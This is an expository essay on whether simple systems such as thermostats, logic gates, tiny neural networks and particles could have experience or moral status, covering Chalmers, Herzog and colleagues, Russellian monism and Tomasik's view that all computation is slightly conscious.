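# Consciousness in simple systems: pancomputationalism, the combination problem and moral status

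## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind ask which things in the world have experiences. Humans do, and most people think dogs and horses do too. Hardly anyone thinks a switch, a thermostat or a handful of nerve cells has experiences. But several theories of consciousness tie experience to a property that very small systems can have, such as carrying information, computing, or passing signals round in a loop. If one of those theories is right, experience is much more common than people suppose, and we have to ask whether such systems matter for their own sake.

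This question draws on two lines of thought. The older is panpsychism, roughly the idea that mind is present even at the most basic level of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the idea appears in early Greek thought, peaked in the nineteenth century, attracted little interest in Western philosophy from the 1930s to the end of the twentieth century, and has since regained support among a growing minority of analytic philosophers. The newer line comes from the theory of computation. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are states of a computing machine, and anyone who takes that seriously needs to know which physical objects compute.

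### Five test cases

A rock is the standard example of a thing without a mind. It has many atoms but almost no organisation. A thermostat has a little organisation, because its temperature sensor works a switch that controls a heater. A logic gate, the smallest working part of a digital computer, takes in one or two signals, each either 0 or 1, and gives out one. A NOT gate, for instance, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

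The other two cases are tiny nervous systems, and they come from Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, a short paper by a psychophysicist, a philosopher and a computational neuroscientist. One consists of two neurons that excite each other, so that activity in either can come back to it by way of its partner. Neuroscientists call a network with such a loop recurrent, and this is about the smallest there is. (The same paper redraws the thermostat as two neurons, a sensory one that connects onto one that works the heater switch, with no connection back. Its loop closes only through the air of the room.)

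The last case is a network of nine neurons in three clusters of three, with strong connections inside each cluster and weak ones between clusters. Herzog and colleagues designed it to meet a criterion of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998, which requires a group of elements to be only loosely tied to its surroundings and to have a rich repertoire of internal states. Nine neurons seem too few for a rich repertoire, so the design gives each neuron a state of p bits, and therefore 2^p possible states. The three neurons of a cluster settle on a common first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The total is less than 200 milliseconds however large p is. With p = 20, a cluster can settle into any of about a million common states. No real neuron could do this, since the twentieth vote would have to finish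 in about a fifth of a microsecond, but the network is a formal model meant to show how few parts the criterion requires.

### Experience, valence, sentience and moral status

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to smell coffee. A smoke alarm also responds to particles in the air, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be one. Experience can be far more basic than thought, and a creature could have it without any beliefs or plans. A subject is whatever has an experience, and one system may contain no subject, one, or several.

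Even humans can respond to something without experiencing it. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a study for the grant-making organisation then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) distinguishes pain, which is always conscious, from nociception, the nervous system's response to damage, which can occur unconsciously. In one of his test cases, he injures his ankle but doesn't notice right away, so any felt pain comes after the damage. Another is a short computer program that only increases a variable called "my_pain", over and over, and would run the same way if the variable were called "my_joy".

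Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Toothache has strongly negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a grey wall has almost none. Sentience, in the narrower of its two common uses, is the capacity for experiences with valence. A creature that saw colours and heard tones but never felt anything as good or bad would have experience without sentience. Muehlhauser describes a similar fictional character, Phenumb, who is conscious but feels nothing when he gets or fails to get what he wants.

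A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong or benefit it. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas smashing the neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. The criteria that Muehlhauser collects from the literature include experience of any kind, experience with valence (that is, pleasant or unpleasant experience), and more demanding capacities such as rational agency. The choice between them matters for simple systems. Suppose a thermostat had some faint experience. It would have moral status if any experience is enough, but if valence is necessary, we couldn't conclude that it does without showing that its experience has valence.

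### Functionalism, automata and implementation

Functionalism is the doctrine that what makes a state a pain, a belief or a desire is the role it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, lead it to believe that its body is damaged, and give it a desire for the state to stop. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire gets in the way. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play this role. On this account, a silicon machine with a state that played the same role would also be in pain.

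Functionalism removes one reason for excluding simple devices, since being made of metal and plastic no longer disqualifies them. But it does not by itself imply that a thermostat has mental states. The role of pain, even in the crude version, involves beliefs and desires, so a functionalist who thinks that a thermostat has neither can deny that any of its states is a pain.

Early functionalists used an abstract machine to explain what a role is. A finite-state automaton has a finite list of internal states, lists of possible inputs and outputs, and a rule that gives the next state S′ and the output O′ for each pair of a state S and an input I. Chalmers writes each line of this rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′) in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). The complete rule for a thermostat that starts heating below 19 °C and stops above 21 °C has six lines.

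| State now | Input (room temperature) | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Below 19 °C | Heating | Heater on |
| Idle | 19 to 21 °C | Idle | Heater off |
| Idle | Above 21 °C | Idle | Heater off |
| Heating | Below 19 °C | Heating | Heater on |
| Heating | 19 to 21 °C | Heating | Heater on |
| Heating | Above 21 °C | Idle | Heater off |

At 20 °C the heater is on if the thermostat was already heating and off if it was idle, so the thermostat's internal state stores one bit about its past. If the two-neuron thermostat's output depends only on the present temperature, it stores nothing about its past, and a table with a single internal state describes it completely.

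Machine state functionalists such as Putnam identified a creature's mental states with states in a table of this kind, though a much larger one, usually with probabilities in place of fixed transitions. They held that every creature with a mind has such a table, which does not imply that everything with such a table has a mind.

To heat a room, a physical system has to implement the table. In the everyday sense, a system implements a computation when it carries the computation out, as a phone carries out the program for its alarm clock. According to Chalmers, the causal structure of the system has to mirror the formal structure of the computation. For the thermostat, one would match "idle" and "heating" to two positions of a lever, the three inputs to ranges of air temperature, and the two outputs to a current that is off or on, and then check all six lines. For example, when the lever is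 in the idle position and the air is below 19 °C, the lever has to reliably move to the heating position and start the current. A clerk with a thermometer, a notepad and a heater switch could implement the same table.

### Three claims that people run together

Panpsychism, as philosophers now discuss it, is the view that the fundamental physical entities, perhaps electrons and quarks, have some extremely basic kind of experience. Constitutive panpsychism, which many panpsychists hold, adds that human experience consists in the experiences of the smaller entities that make us up, much as a party consists in certain people dancing and drinking. Neither view is about computation.

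Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, and by itself it implies nothing about experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) distinguishes a limited form, on which every system performs some computations, from an unlimited form, on which every system performs all of them. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures, each a degree above the last. If we label those temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, they match the sequence a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. On a very permissive account of implementation, the rock has implemented the gate. On stricter accounts it has not, because the sun caused the warming and nothing about the rock guarantees the next step.

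Computational sufficiency is the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind. It leaves open which computation is right and which objects implement it. Someone could accept the thesis and still think that only brains and a few future machines implement that computation.

Two of these claims, computational sufficiency and unlimited pancomputationalism, together imply that rocks have minds. If computational sufficiency is true of minds like a human reader's, then there is a computation C such that anything that implements C has a mind of that kind. If unlimited pancomputationalism is also true, a rock implements every computation, including C, so it has a mind like the reader's. The argument applies to any rock, whichever computation C is. By the same reasoning, the rock also has every other kind of mind for which some computation suffices.

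Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, and took this to count against computational theories of mind. Chalmers (1996) says in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that anyone who accepts Putnam's result must either embrace an extreme form of panpsychism or give up computational sufficiency, the claim that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind. Shagrir thinks the threat is the implication that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

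Limited pancomputationalism does not imply that a rock has a mind, even when combined with computational sufficiency. Chalmers accepts both views. He holds that every physical system implements some computation, if only the trivial one with a single state, but the rock's computations need not include C. Concluding that the rock has even a faint experience would require a much stronger premise, that any computation is enough for some experience.

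Panpsychism does not imply that a thermostat is a subject. A whole can lack a property that all its parts have, as a queue has no heartbeat even though everyone in it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that a panpsychist need not attribute mental properties to a rock, only to its fundamental parts. Likewise, each particle in a thermostat might be a subject of experience while the thermostat itself is not. To conclude that the thermostat is also a subject, a panpsychist needs a principle for when small experiences combine into a larger one. The difficulty of finding such a principle is called the combination problem.

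### Three claims that cannot all be true

Herzog and colleagues argue that for each model of consciousness they consider there is a very small network that satisfies the model and that nobody would want to call conscious. If recurrence is sufficient for experience, two neurons that excite each other must have experience. If Tononi and Edelman's kind of complexity is sufficient, nine neurons must. Their argument contains a conflict between three claims, each of which has some appeal:

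1. Some simple property is enough for experience.
2. Some simple systems have that property.
3. No simple system has experience.

Any two of these rule out the other. A scientific or philosophical theory would have to establish the first, and inspecting the system can often settle the second. The third rests mostly on intuition. Herzog and colleagues offer no experiment to show that two neurons have no experience, and write only that one would not like to attribute consciousness to so small a network.

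Panpsychists give up the third claim, since a particle is as simple as a system can be, though they may still deny that a thermostat is a subject. People who think all computation is conscious to some degree also give up the claim, as do defenders of integrated information theory, which ties experience to how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its separated parts. The concession can be small, as in the reply, mentioned by Herzog and his co-authors, that each small network has some almost vanishing consciousness.

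Others reject the first claim and hold that experience takes more than any simple property. The small network argument tends to support this view, because its proponents regard recurrence, attention and complexity as necessary but not sufficient. They conclude that something must be added, but do not say what. It must be something a small network cannot supply, and they think attention does not qualify, because one extra input from a second small group of neurons is enough to model it.

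A theorist can instead reject the second claim, keeping the simple property but setting stricter conditions for having it. For example, they could say that computing is enough for experience but that rocks do not compute. This works better for rocks than for logic gates, which engineers build to compute.

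## The case for experience in thermostats and particles

Philosophers have argued in two different ways that very simple things might have experience. One argument starts from human perception and works down to devices that handle almost no information. The other starts from the complaint that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is. David Chalmers took both arguments seriously in the 1990s, although they lead to different conclusions.

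### From a network to a thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd proposed connectionist networks as models of conscious experience. These networks consist of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that pass signals to each other. His main example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers replied that if something as simple as a network can model conscious experience, it is faint-hearted to stop at networks, and he asked what it is like to be a thermostat.

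He begins by comparing a network with a thermostat. Both take an input, apply a quick nonlinear transformation and produce an output. The network has a few more units, but he argues that if we can learn about consciousness from a model with five units, we should be able to learn something from a model with one.

He then applies Lloyd's own conditions. Lloyd wanted a network that we can interpret as representing a world, and that divides up that world in a way similar in structure to ours. NETtalk qualifies because it captures distinctions between the sounds of English. The thermostat also qualifies, because we can interpret it as representing temperature and it captures the most obvious distinction in temperature, between hot and cold.

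Lloyd also emphasised superposition, where a network holds several pieces of information at once across the same units, much as someone looking at a Tudor cottage takes in many aspects of it together. A thermostat can't do this. Chalmers describes a two-unit "superthermostat" that could, but argues that we don't need it. He imagines a traumatised creature that has become blind to every distinction humans can sense except hot and cold. Its experience would involve no superposition, but there would still be something it is like to be that creature. He concludes that experience need not be rich, so the ordinary thermostat will do as a model.

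Chalmers's imagined creature, which feels only hot and cold, is a good reason to think that an experience can be that simple. But because Chalmers stipulates that the creature can feel, it gives us no reason to think that anything that distinguishes hot from cold has an experience. We imagine the creature by starting with an animal, which has whatever makes feeling possible in animals, and removing everything it feels except temperature. We never had grounds for thinking that a thermostat has the capacity to feel.

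Chalmers suspects that Lloyd's reasoning contains some deep insight and some terrible mistake, and he doesn't claim to have proved anything about thermostats. The insight is that it is remarkably hard to find a demanding condition for experience. The ability to report experiences can't be required, since dogs and cats have experiences but can't report them. The ability to think about one's experiences also seems unnecessary, since we apparently experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them. Some people suggest complexity, but complexity matters only for what it makes possible. Living things need it to adapt and reproduce, and anyone who thinks consciousness needs it should be able to say what it contributes. To Chalmers, the most essential features of a process such as colour vision seem to be that it discriminates between things and makes the result available for controlling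 behaviour, both of which a thermostat does in a small way.

Lloyd conceded that the neural network NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than that NETtalk is conscious. He argues that a model should explain what it models, but nothing about NETtalk's units and connections explains why there should be any experience at all, and adding more units would not help. He concludes that our theories may have to treat experience as a basic fact, with laws connecting it to physical processes.

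### Information with two sides

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) proposes a candidate for such a law. It uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's notion of information, which has nothing to do with meaning. A thing carries information in this sense simply by being in one of several possible states.

A light switch can stand in infinitely many positions. The light is on when the switch is all the way up or a quarter of the way down, and off when it is more than about a third of the way down. Differences within each range don't affect the light, so the switch has only two states with respect to its effect on the light. Similarly, a scratch on the back of a compact disc makes no difference to the player, so the disc's information state stays the same.

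Experiences also differ in orderly ways. Colours as we experience them vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so each has a place in a three-dimensional space. The visual system sorts light along three dimensions too. Every difference a person experiences between two colours corresponds to a difference in the brain that can affect what the person says and does. Chalmers suggests that the same information occurs both as a physical process and as an experience. According to his double-aspect principle, information has a physical side and an experiential side.

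Chalmers's main argument that experience depends on information starts from why people say that they are conscious. When someone sees a red patch, the parts of the brain that produce speech have no access to the wavelength of the light or to how fast neurons are firing. They receive only the colour's position in a three-dimensional colour space, so a person asked how red differs from green can only answer that they are just different. Chalmers thinks that any system with this kind of access to its own states would naturally talk of indescribable qualities, and that a purely mechanical account could explain why. He argues that if information explains why we judge that we have experiences, it would be an odd coincidence if the experiences depended on something else.

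This reasoning has some force for creatures that make such judgements. A thermostat doesn't make them, so to include it we have to assume that information in general is linked to experience, even in devices that have no views about themselves.

In its unrestricted form the principle applies to all information, and since there is information wherever one thing causes another, there is experience everywhere. Chalmers's thermostat has three states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing, so it would have three kinds of experience. He warns that even comparing them to all-black, all-white and all-grey visual fields makes them too rich, because a visual field has width and height. He imagines something like an unarticulated "flash", in a device with no intelligence, thoughts or sense of itself.

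Chalmers did not hold this view firmly. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he wrote that information, "or at least some information", has two aspects, and called the idea particularly speculative. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he is much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical, tied to it by laws, than that panpsychism is true. He suspected that the principle needs some restriction, perhaps to information that gets amplified so that it has large effects, and that simple devices might still qualify. He also thought it more likely than not that the key to a fundamental theory lay elsewhere. According to Wilson's *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* (2018), Chalmers has since said he prefers idealism to panpsychism.

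### Does the series ever reach zero?

Chalmers moves down a scale of complexity to make a conscious thermostat seem less absurd. Humans have experience, dogs surely do, and mice very probably do too. Mice make many perceptual distinctions and may well have an experience for each. He sees little reason to stop at lizards, fish or slugs. He continues down to small neural networks and finally thermostats, and asks where experience is supposed to "wink out".

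If experience disappears while perception is still fairly complex, then either an animal with complex experience differs only slightly from a simpler one with none, or experience fades faster than perception, so that some animals distinguish many things but consciously experience hardly any of them. Chalmers finds the first unlikely and the second strange. It seems more natural to him that experience and perception get simpler together, until both reach their simplest form in something like a thermostat.

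He adds an argument about the cut-off. It would be odd if a system with n parts had no experience and a system with n + 1 parts did. We can shrug at the same puzzle about baldness, because the word "bald" is vague and nothing hangs on the exact number of hairs. But he doubts that it could be vague whether there is something it is like to be a system. If it isn't vague, the cut-off has to be sharp, and any particular place for it looks arbitrary. Besides, if experience is a fundamental property, we would expect to find it all over the universe, as we do with the other fundamental properties, and not just in a few complex systems that appeared late in its history. (Brian Tomasik, who holds that all computation has some consciousness, avoids a cut-off by making consciousness a matter of degree.)

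Chalmers admits that none of this demonstrates that thermostats have experiences. A series can shrink smoothly and still reach zero. As someone walks out of the sea up a gently sloping beach, the water gets shallower without any sudden drop until there is none, and at each point there is definitely water or definitely not. In his commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers himself describes a continuum that runs from systems with rich experience to "systems with no experience at all". We therefore need a reason to think that thermostats still have some experience. The dilemma about perception does not provide one, since it only counts against the idea that experience disappears while perception is still complex. Experience could fade along with perception and be gone before we get to thermostats.

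A sharp cut-off doesn't have to be arbitrary, either. In Herzog and colleagues' two-neuron thermostat, signals pass only one way. Adding a single connection in the other direction creates a loop, which the network didn't have before. If experience required loops, the obvious place for the cut-off would be between one connection and two. This doesn't show that experience does require them, and Chalmers can fairly ask his critics to name the missing ingredient and say why it matters. He sees no ingredient that is obviously required, but there may be one that isn't obvious.

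Wilson, a philosopher at York and the City University of New York, limits consciousness to animals, by which she means living individuals that move themselves about and protect themselves. She thinks consciousness evolved because it helps them do so. Some stroke patients, for example, ignore everything on their left, and as a result may leave food on one side of the plate or fail to notice a car. She thinks coral is unlikely to feel pain, because it is fixed to the sea floor and couldn't get away from anything that hurt it. She also argues that if she had no language, had never invented anything and behaved no more flexibly than a thermostat, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious, as it is with a corpse. She calls this a sensible but incomplete answer to Chalmers.

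Wilson's argument is incomplete, partly for a reason she raises herself. Animals benefit from having weight, since it stops them flying off the earth, and each species has evolved a range of body weights that suits its way of life. But evolution did not create weight, and stones have it too. If experience is like weight, natural selection has shaped animals' experiences out of something that already existed, and thermostats may have a little of it. Wilson's argument does show that there is a principled reason to attribute experience only to animals, so people can deny it to thermostats without drawing an arbitrary line.

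### What makes a thermostat one system

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, thinks it is a mistake to put brains and thermostats on the same scale at all. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, he argues that a thermostat processes information about temperature only from the point of view of someone who can see both the thermostat and the room. If we replaced its temperature sensor with a random number generator, the rest of the device would work in the same way. From the inside, there could only be a signal that goes on and off, so even a conscious thermostat could not be conscious of temperature.

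This is a good objection to the claim that a thermostat represents hot and cold, but it is weaker against the double-aspect principle, because the information states in that principle don't have to be about anything. A commenter on Brette's post pointed out that injecting a current into someone's visual cortex makes them see a flash where there is no light. The flash is still an experience, even though no light caused it.

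Brette also uses an example from the television series *Bewitched*, in which the heroine twitches her nose and everybody else freezes. When they unfreeze, they haven't noticed anything. He takes it as clear that nobody experiences anything while frozen, and infers that a thermostat in one fixed state experiences nothing either, because experience requires change. Chalmers had wondered about the same case and said he didn't know. Brette leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have an experience, since they keep changing as they act on each other.

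That raises the question of which system we are talking about. The candidates include the sensor alone, the sensor with the switch, both with the heater, and all three with the room, whose air carries heat back to the sensor. Each can be in several states that affect something else. Brette makes a related complaint about integrated information theory, which he thinks has no sensible definition of a conscious subject. He argues that if part of a conscious thing can be a further conscious thing, one brain would produce infinitely many minds.

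Chalmers has a partial answer. We single out a thermostat as an information-processing device, so there is one obvious set of states to associate with it, whereas we single out a rock merely as an object. He would therefore say, loosely, that the thermostat has experiences, but only that the rock contains systems that have them. This settles how to talk about thermostats and rocks, but it doesn't seem to settle which systems have experiences. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, and the strip would bend the same way if someone were using it as a bookmark. If there are facts about what has experiences, they shouldn't depend on what people use the strip for. Chalmers also noticed that drawing the causal pathways slightly differently might put a number of nearly identical subjects of experience in his own head, which he found harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

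### What matter is, apart from what it does

The other argument for experience in simple things starts from a point about physics that Bertrand Russell developed in the 1920s, and it does not involve information processing. Philosophers now use the name Russellian monism for the family of views that grew out of that point.

Russell thought that the equations of physics describe how things change but not what changes. On the latter, he wrote, "physics is silent" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*). Physicists explain mass by how things with mass behave, for instance how forces accelerate them, and they explain forces by their effects on things with properties such as mass and charge. The rules of chess similarly specify how a bishop moves, and they would be the same whether the bishop was wood or ivory.

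The panpsychist version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physics describes only the structure of matter and how it behaves.
2. There must be something that has this structure and behaves in this way, with an intrinsic nature, meaning a nature of its own apart from its relations to other things.
3. The only intrinsic nature that we know directly is that of experience.
4. So matter may be experiential throughout.

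The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave a version of the third premise in 1928. He saw physics as a matter of instrument readings. His own brain was the one object for which he had some other access to what lay behind the readings, and he found consciousness there. He expected what lay behind the other readings to be continuous with this, although he did not suppose that it always had the more specialised features of consciousness.

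The assumption that experience is the inner nature of matter is attractive partly because it would solve two problems. It would identify what has the structure that physics describes, and it would give experience a place among physical causes. Dualists have struggled with the second problem since 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia challenged Descartes's separation of mind from body. If experience is the inner nature of the things that push and pull each other, it doesn't have to act on matter from outside. Robert Howell has questioned this benefit. If a different inner nature could have underlain an electron's negative charge, and everything would still have happened the same way, then the inner nature seems to be "just along for the causal ride". One reply is that causal relations in general could have been different, and we don't usually conclude from this that causes do nothing.

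A physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical, can object to the argument at more than one point. The first premise is fairly safe. Even a ball's roundness, which looks like something that belongs to the ball itself, seems to consist in the structural arrangement of its parts. The second premise is easier to reject, and some philosophers think that there is nothing but structure at any level. To Russellian monists this leaves a world without any substance, and Chalmers calls it "strangely insubstantial". But the view can be strange without being contradictory, and no experiment in physics could show that there is something more than structure.

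Other physicalists accept all three premises but reject the conclusion. Knowing only one intrinsic nature is weak evidence about what the others are like. Someone who knows metal only from a gold ring shouldn't conclude that the centre of the earth is gold. Chalmers himself claims only that experience is "as likely a candidate as any other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position of Russellian physicalists, who hold that the hidden properties of matter are physical and involve no experience on their own, but can make up experience when arranged in the right way. On this view an electron would feel nothing, and a brain might have the right arrangement while a thermostat does not.

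Panpsychists reply that this only moves the difficulty. Wilson reports Galen Strawson's argument that when something new emerges from simpler ingredients, we must in principle be able to understand how. We can understand how birds make a flock, or how cold makes snowflakes from water vapour. Strawson thinks we could never understand in this way how ingredients entirely without experience could add up to experience, so the ingredients must have had it all along. The main disagreement is over whether it is impossible for experience to come from what has none. If it is, the physicalist version fails, along with a good deal of ordinary physicalism. But we may be unable to imagine how it happens only because we know so little about the hidden properties. Panpsychists also have a gap to fill in their own account, the combination problem.

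Panpsychists also have to explain why a particle's inner nature counts as experience. Most expect it to be very unlike seeing red or feeling pain. Amy Kind has argued that if it is different enough, we may doubt that it should be called experience.

### The thermostat or its particles

Suppose someone smashes a thermostat with a hammer. If experience accompanies the information in the device, the experience that accompanied heating, cooling and doing nothing ends, because nothing is left that switches between those states. The fragments would carry their own information, and on the unrestricted principle they would have their own experiences. If experience is instead the inner nature of electrons and quarks, smashing the thermostat doesn't end it, because every electron in the wreckage has the same kind of inner nature as before.

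For Chalmers, the subject is the whole thermostat, or more exactly something that stands to the thermostat as a person stands to their brain, rather than a little observer hidden inside it. He ties experience to how the device works, and thinks a silicon copy of a brain with the same fine-grained organisation would have the same experiences as the original. The argument from intrinsic nature gives organisation no such role. Strawson accepts experience in the smallest physical things but denies it to everyday inanimate objects, including thermostats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some panpsychists instead attribute the basic experience to the cosmos as a whole.

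The argument from intrinsic nature gives us no reason to single out logic gates or pairs of neurons. A gate contains the same kinds of fundamental particles as a rock or a corpse, and by this argument it is no more likely than they are to be a subject in its own right. The gate's switching between 0 and 1 matters only under the information argument.

Chalmers tried to unite the two in a slogan: "Experience is information from the inside; physics is information from the outside." But if the experiences of particles already form the inner side of everything physical in the thermostat, the thermostat's own experience seems to have nothing left to be the inner side of. He could add a separate law that gives the thermostat its own experience, but the theory would then lose much of its elegance. He saw more promise in the idea that small experiences might combine according to the information they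 jointly carry, regardless of their positions in space. He could not say how this would work, and he called it the hardest problem for any view of this kind.

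## The view that all computation has some consciousness

Chalmers has to ask how small experiences combine because he treats experience as something beyond physical processes. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, denies that experience is anything beyond those processes. He still concludes that everything, even a single electron, is conscious to some degree, which may be tiny.

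### Nothing over and above the process

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) starts with a case where our ordinary idea of consciousness goes wrong. Suppose we describe to a man on the street everything your brain does, including the firing neurons and the brain waves, without using words such as "vision" and "feeling". He would very likely conclude that the machine we described was not conscious. Tomasik thinks that if we can't even use our idea of consciousness to predict that we are conscious, we shouldn't trust it to judge whether insects are.

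This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a mechanism is "only" a mechanism, but it doesn't show that thermostats are conscious. Someone who judges every system to be unconscious from its physical description will be wrong about brains but may still be right about everything else.

Tomasik thinks consciousness is the computing that a brain does. He thinks that if a complete neuroscience let us trace every thought and feeling in the brain, nothing would remain to explain. Chalmers disagrees. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, he says that for any function we explain, we can still ask why performing it comes with experience. Tomasik denies that there is any such further question, which makes him what philosophers call a type-A materialist, or type-A physicalist.

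He also sees no natural place to draw a line between conscious and unconscious processes. Some brain signals reach the areas responsible for memory and speech, so we can report them and call them conscious. Others stay local. He regards the difference as one of degree, because a signal can reach more or fewer areas. He finds no sharp break between brains and the rest of nature either. He uses "computation" to mean any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions, which includes every physical process, and he notes that he could have written "physical processes" throughout the essay instead. Whether everything computes in a stricter sense is a separate question.

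This view is panpsychism without the inner natures that Russellian panpsychists attribute to matter. Tomasik argues that if such a nature affected how a thing behaves, a full account of the thing's behaviour would include that nature, and if it had no effect, it would explain nothing. He also avoids the usual combination problem, because he doesn't claim that a person's consciousness is made up of the consciousness of particles. He thinks the whole brain is conscious in its own way because of what it does as a whole, and that its parts and the larger systems it belongs to are also conscious in their own ways.

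He calls this a "poetic" panpsychism. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he says he could equally call his position reductionism, which identifies consciousness with certain processes, or eliminativism, which drops the concept in favour of more precise ones. He compares consciousness with élan vital, the special force that people once thought living things had. We could redefine élan vital as the properties that make things alive, stop using the term, or say that even atoms have a trace of it, and we would be describing the same world in each case.

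The view doesn't attribute human feelings to simple things. While carrying flies outside in a plastic bag, Tomasik once wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, which moves protons across a membrane. He decided it wasn't, because the feeling of carrying flies depends on what he sees and understands and the effort he makes, and a proton pump has none of the machinery for that.

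### Why nothing scores zero

Tomasik treats "consciousness" as a loose concept, like "life" or "table". The things we readily call conscious share many features, such as learning, remembering, avoiding damage and keeping track of their own states. If each feature is a dimension in a space, typical conscious beings form a cluster, and anything else lies at some distance from its centre. An electron is very far from the centre, but the distance is finite, so Tomasik says it fits the concept slightly. He would say the same about life. Viruses partly fit that concept because they have genes and evolve, though they have no metabolism of their own, and even rocks fit it slightly because they absorb energy and split into smaller rocks.

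Tomasik prefers a cluster of features to a single test because a few lines of code can pass almost any simple test. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he gives the example of a program that checks whether its variable "mood" is set to "happy" or "sad" and picks "smile" or "cry" accordingly. In a sense, the program checks its own feelings before it acts. He also describes a program that chooses between actions by looking up a stored value for each. He then adds a function called "ImagineTakingAction", which only looks up the same value, and asks whether the program now imagines its future.

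Tomasik thinks that such programs matter very little compared with a human, because so much more happens in a human. He similarly takes Herzog and colleagues' small network argument to show only that current theories allow for tiny brains with little consciousness.

### Scoring a thermostat, a program and a mouse

To illustrate how people judge whether something is conscious, Tomasik uses a weighted sum with 2 points for being human, 0.7 for having eyes, 0.3 for learning from reward, and so on. He doesn't defend these weights. The table below does the same for three systems and three features, using invented weights and invented scores out of 10.

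The program in the table learns from reward. It stores an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and corrects that estimate when the actual reward differs from the predicted reward. It scores high on memory because it can recall a million estimates exactly. The thermostat scores 2 on self-monitoring because it keeps measuring a temperature that its own heater changes.

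| System | Self-monitoring | Learning | Memory | Total with equal weights | Total with 90% on self-monitoring | Total with 90% on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Program | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.33 | 1.50 | 8.30 |
| Mouse | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.00 | 6.15 | 7.00 |

(In the last two columns, the other two features each have a weight of 5%.) With equal weights, the mouse ranks first and the thermostat last. The thermostat ranks above the program if self-monitoring has the most weight, and the program ranks above the mouse if memory does. Only the weights differ between these rankings. Tomasik accepts this and says people who disagree about which minds are conscious are giving weight to different features. He thinks facts still matter, since we need to study mice to know what their brains can do, but he doesn't think any fact makes one set of weights correct.

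A weighted sum doesn't guarantee that everything is slightly conscious, because a rock with 0 for all three features gets a total of 0 whatever the weights are. Tomasik's claim that nothing scores zero depends on measuring distance from the centre of the cluster instead. Suppose the centre is at 10 for every feature. The mouse is then 5.4 units away and the rock 17.3. If we define fit as 1 divided by (1 + distance), the mouse scores about 0.16 and the rock about 0.05, which would make the rock about a third as conscious as the mouse. That is hard to believe. If fit instead shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each unit of distance, the mouse scores about 150,000 times as much as the rock. The rock scores above zero under both formulas, but a formula that gives zero to anything more than 15 units away would exclude both the rock and the thermostat (at 15.7 units).

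### Electrons and furniture

Tomasik discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser in October 2016, while Muehlhauser was working on his 2017 report. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik*, both were physicalists and functionalists, and both expected no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, just as there is none between software that recognises faces and software that doesn't.

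Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagree about whether anything completely lacks consciousness. Muehlhauser thinks a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness. Tomasik thinks features such as learning each add to a system's consciousness, and that everything fits the concept at least slightly.

Multiplying the scores in the table instead of adding them gives a crude version of Muehlhauser's view. The thermostat then gets 0 because it doesn't learn, the program gets 27 and the mouse gets 336. But the product is above 0 whenever every feature is present, and Muehlhauser also cares about how the features work together. He says he wouldn't care morally about a system that imitated a human brain by looking up its responses in a giant table, even if it took far more computational steps than the brain does. Tomasik says in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*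 that a lookup table is probably not conscious, but in *Flavors of Computation* he grants it a vague and shallow kind of consciousness.

Muehlhauser's main objection is that we don't apply other concepts to everything to some degree, as Tomasik does with consciousness. The word "furniture" has no precise boundary, but an electron isn't furniture even to a very small degree. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs. He says Tomasik's panpsychism is just an uninformative case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

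Tomasik agrees that people don't ordinarily talk like this, but argues that small degrees of fit matter to an agent trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would need to decide how far an electron counts as a table, because there are so many electrons. This shows that the agent needs a rule for electrons, but the rule could be that an electron doesn't count as a table at all.

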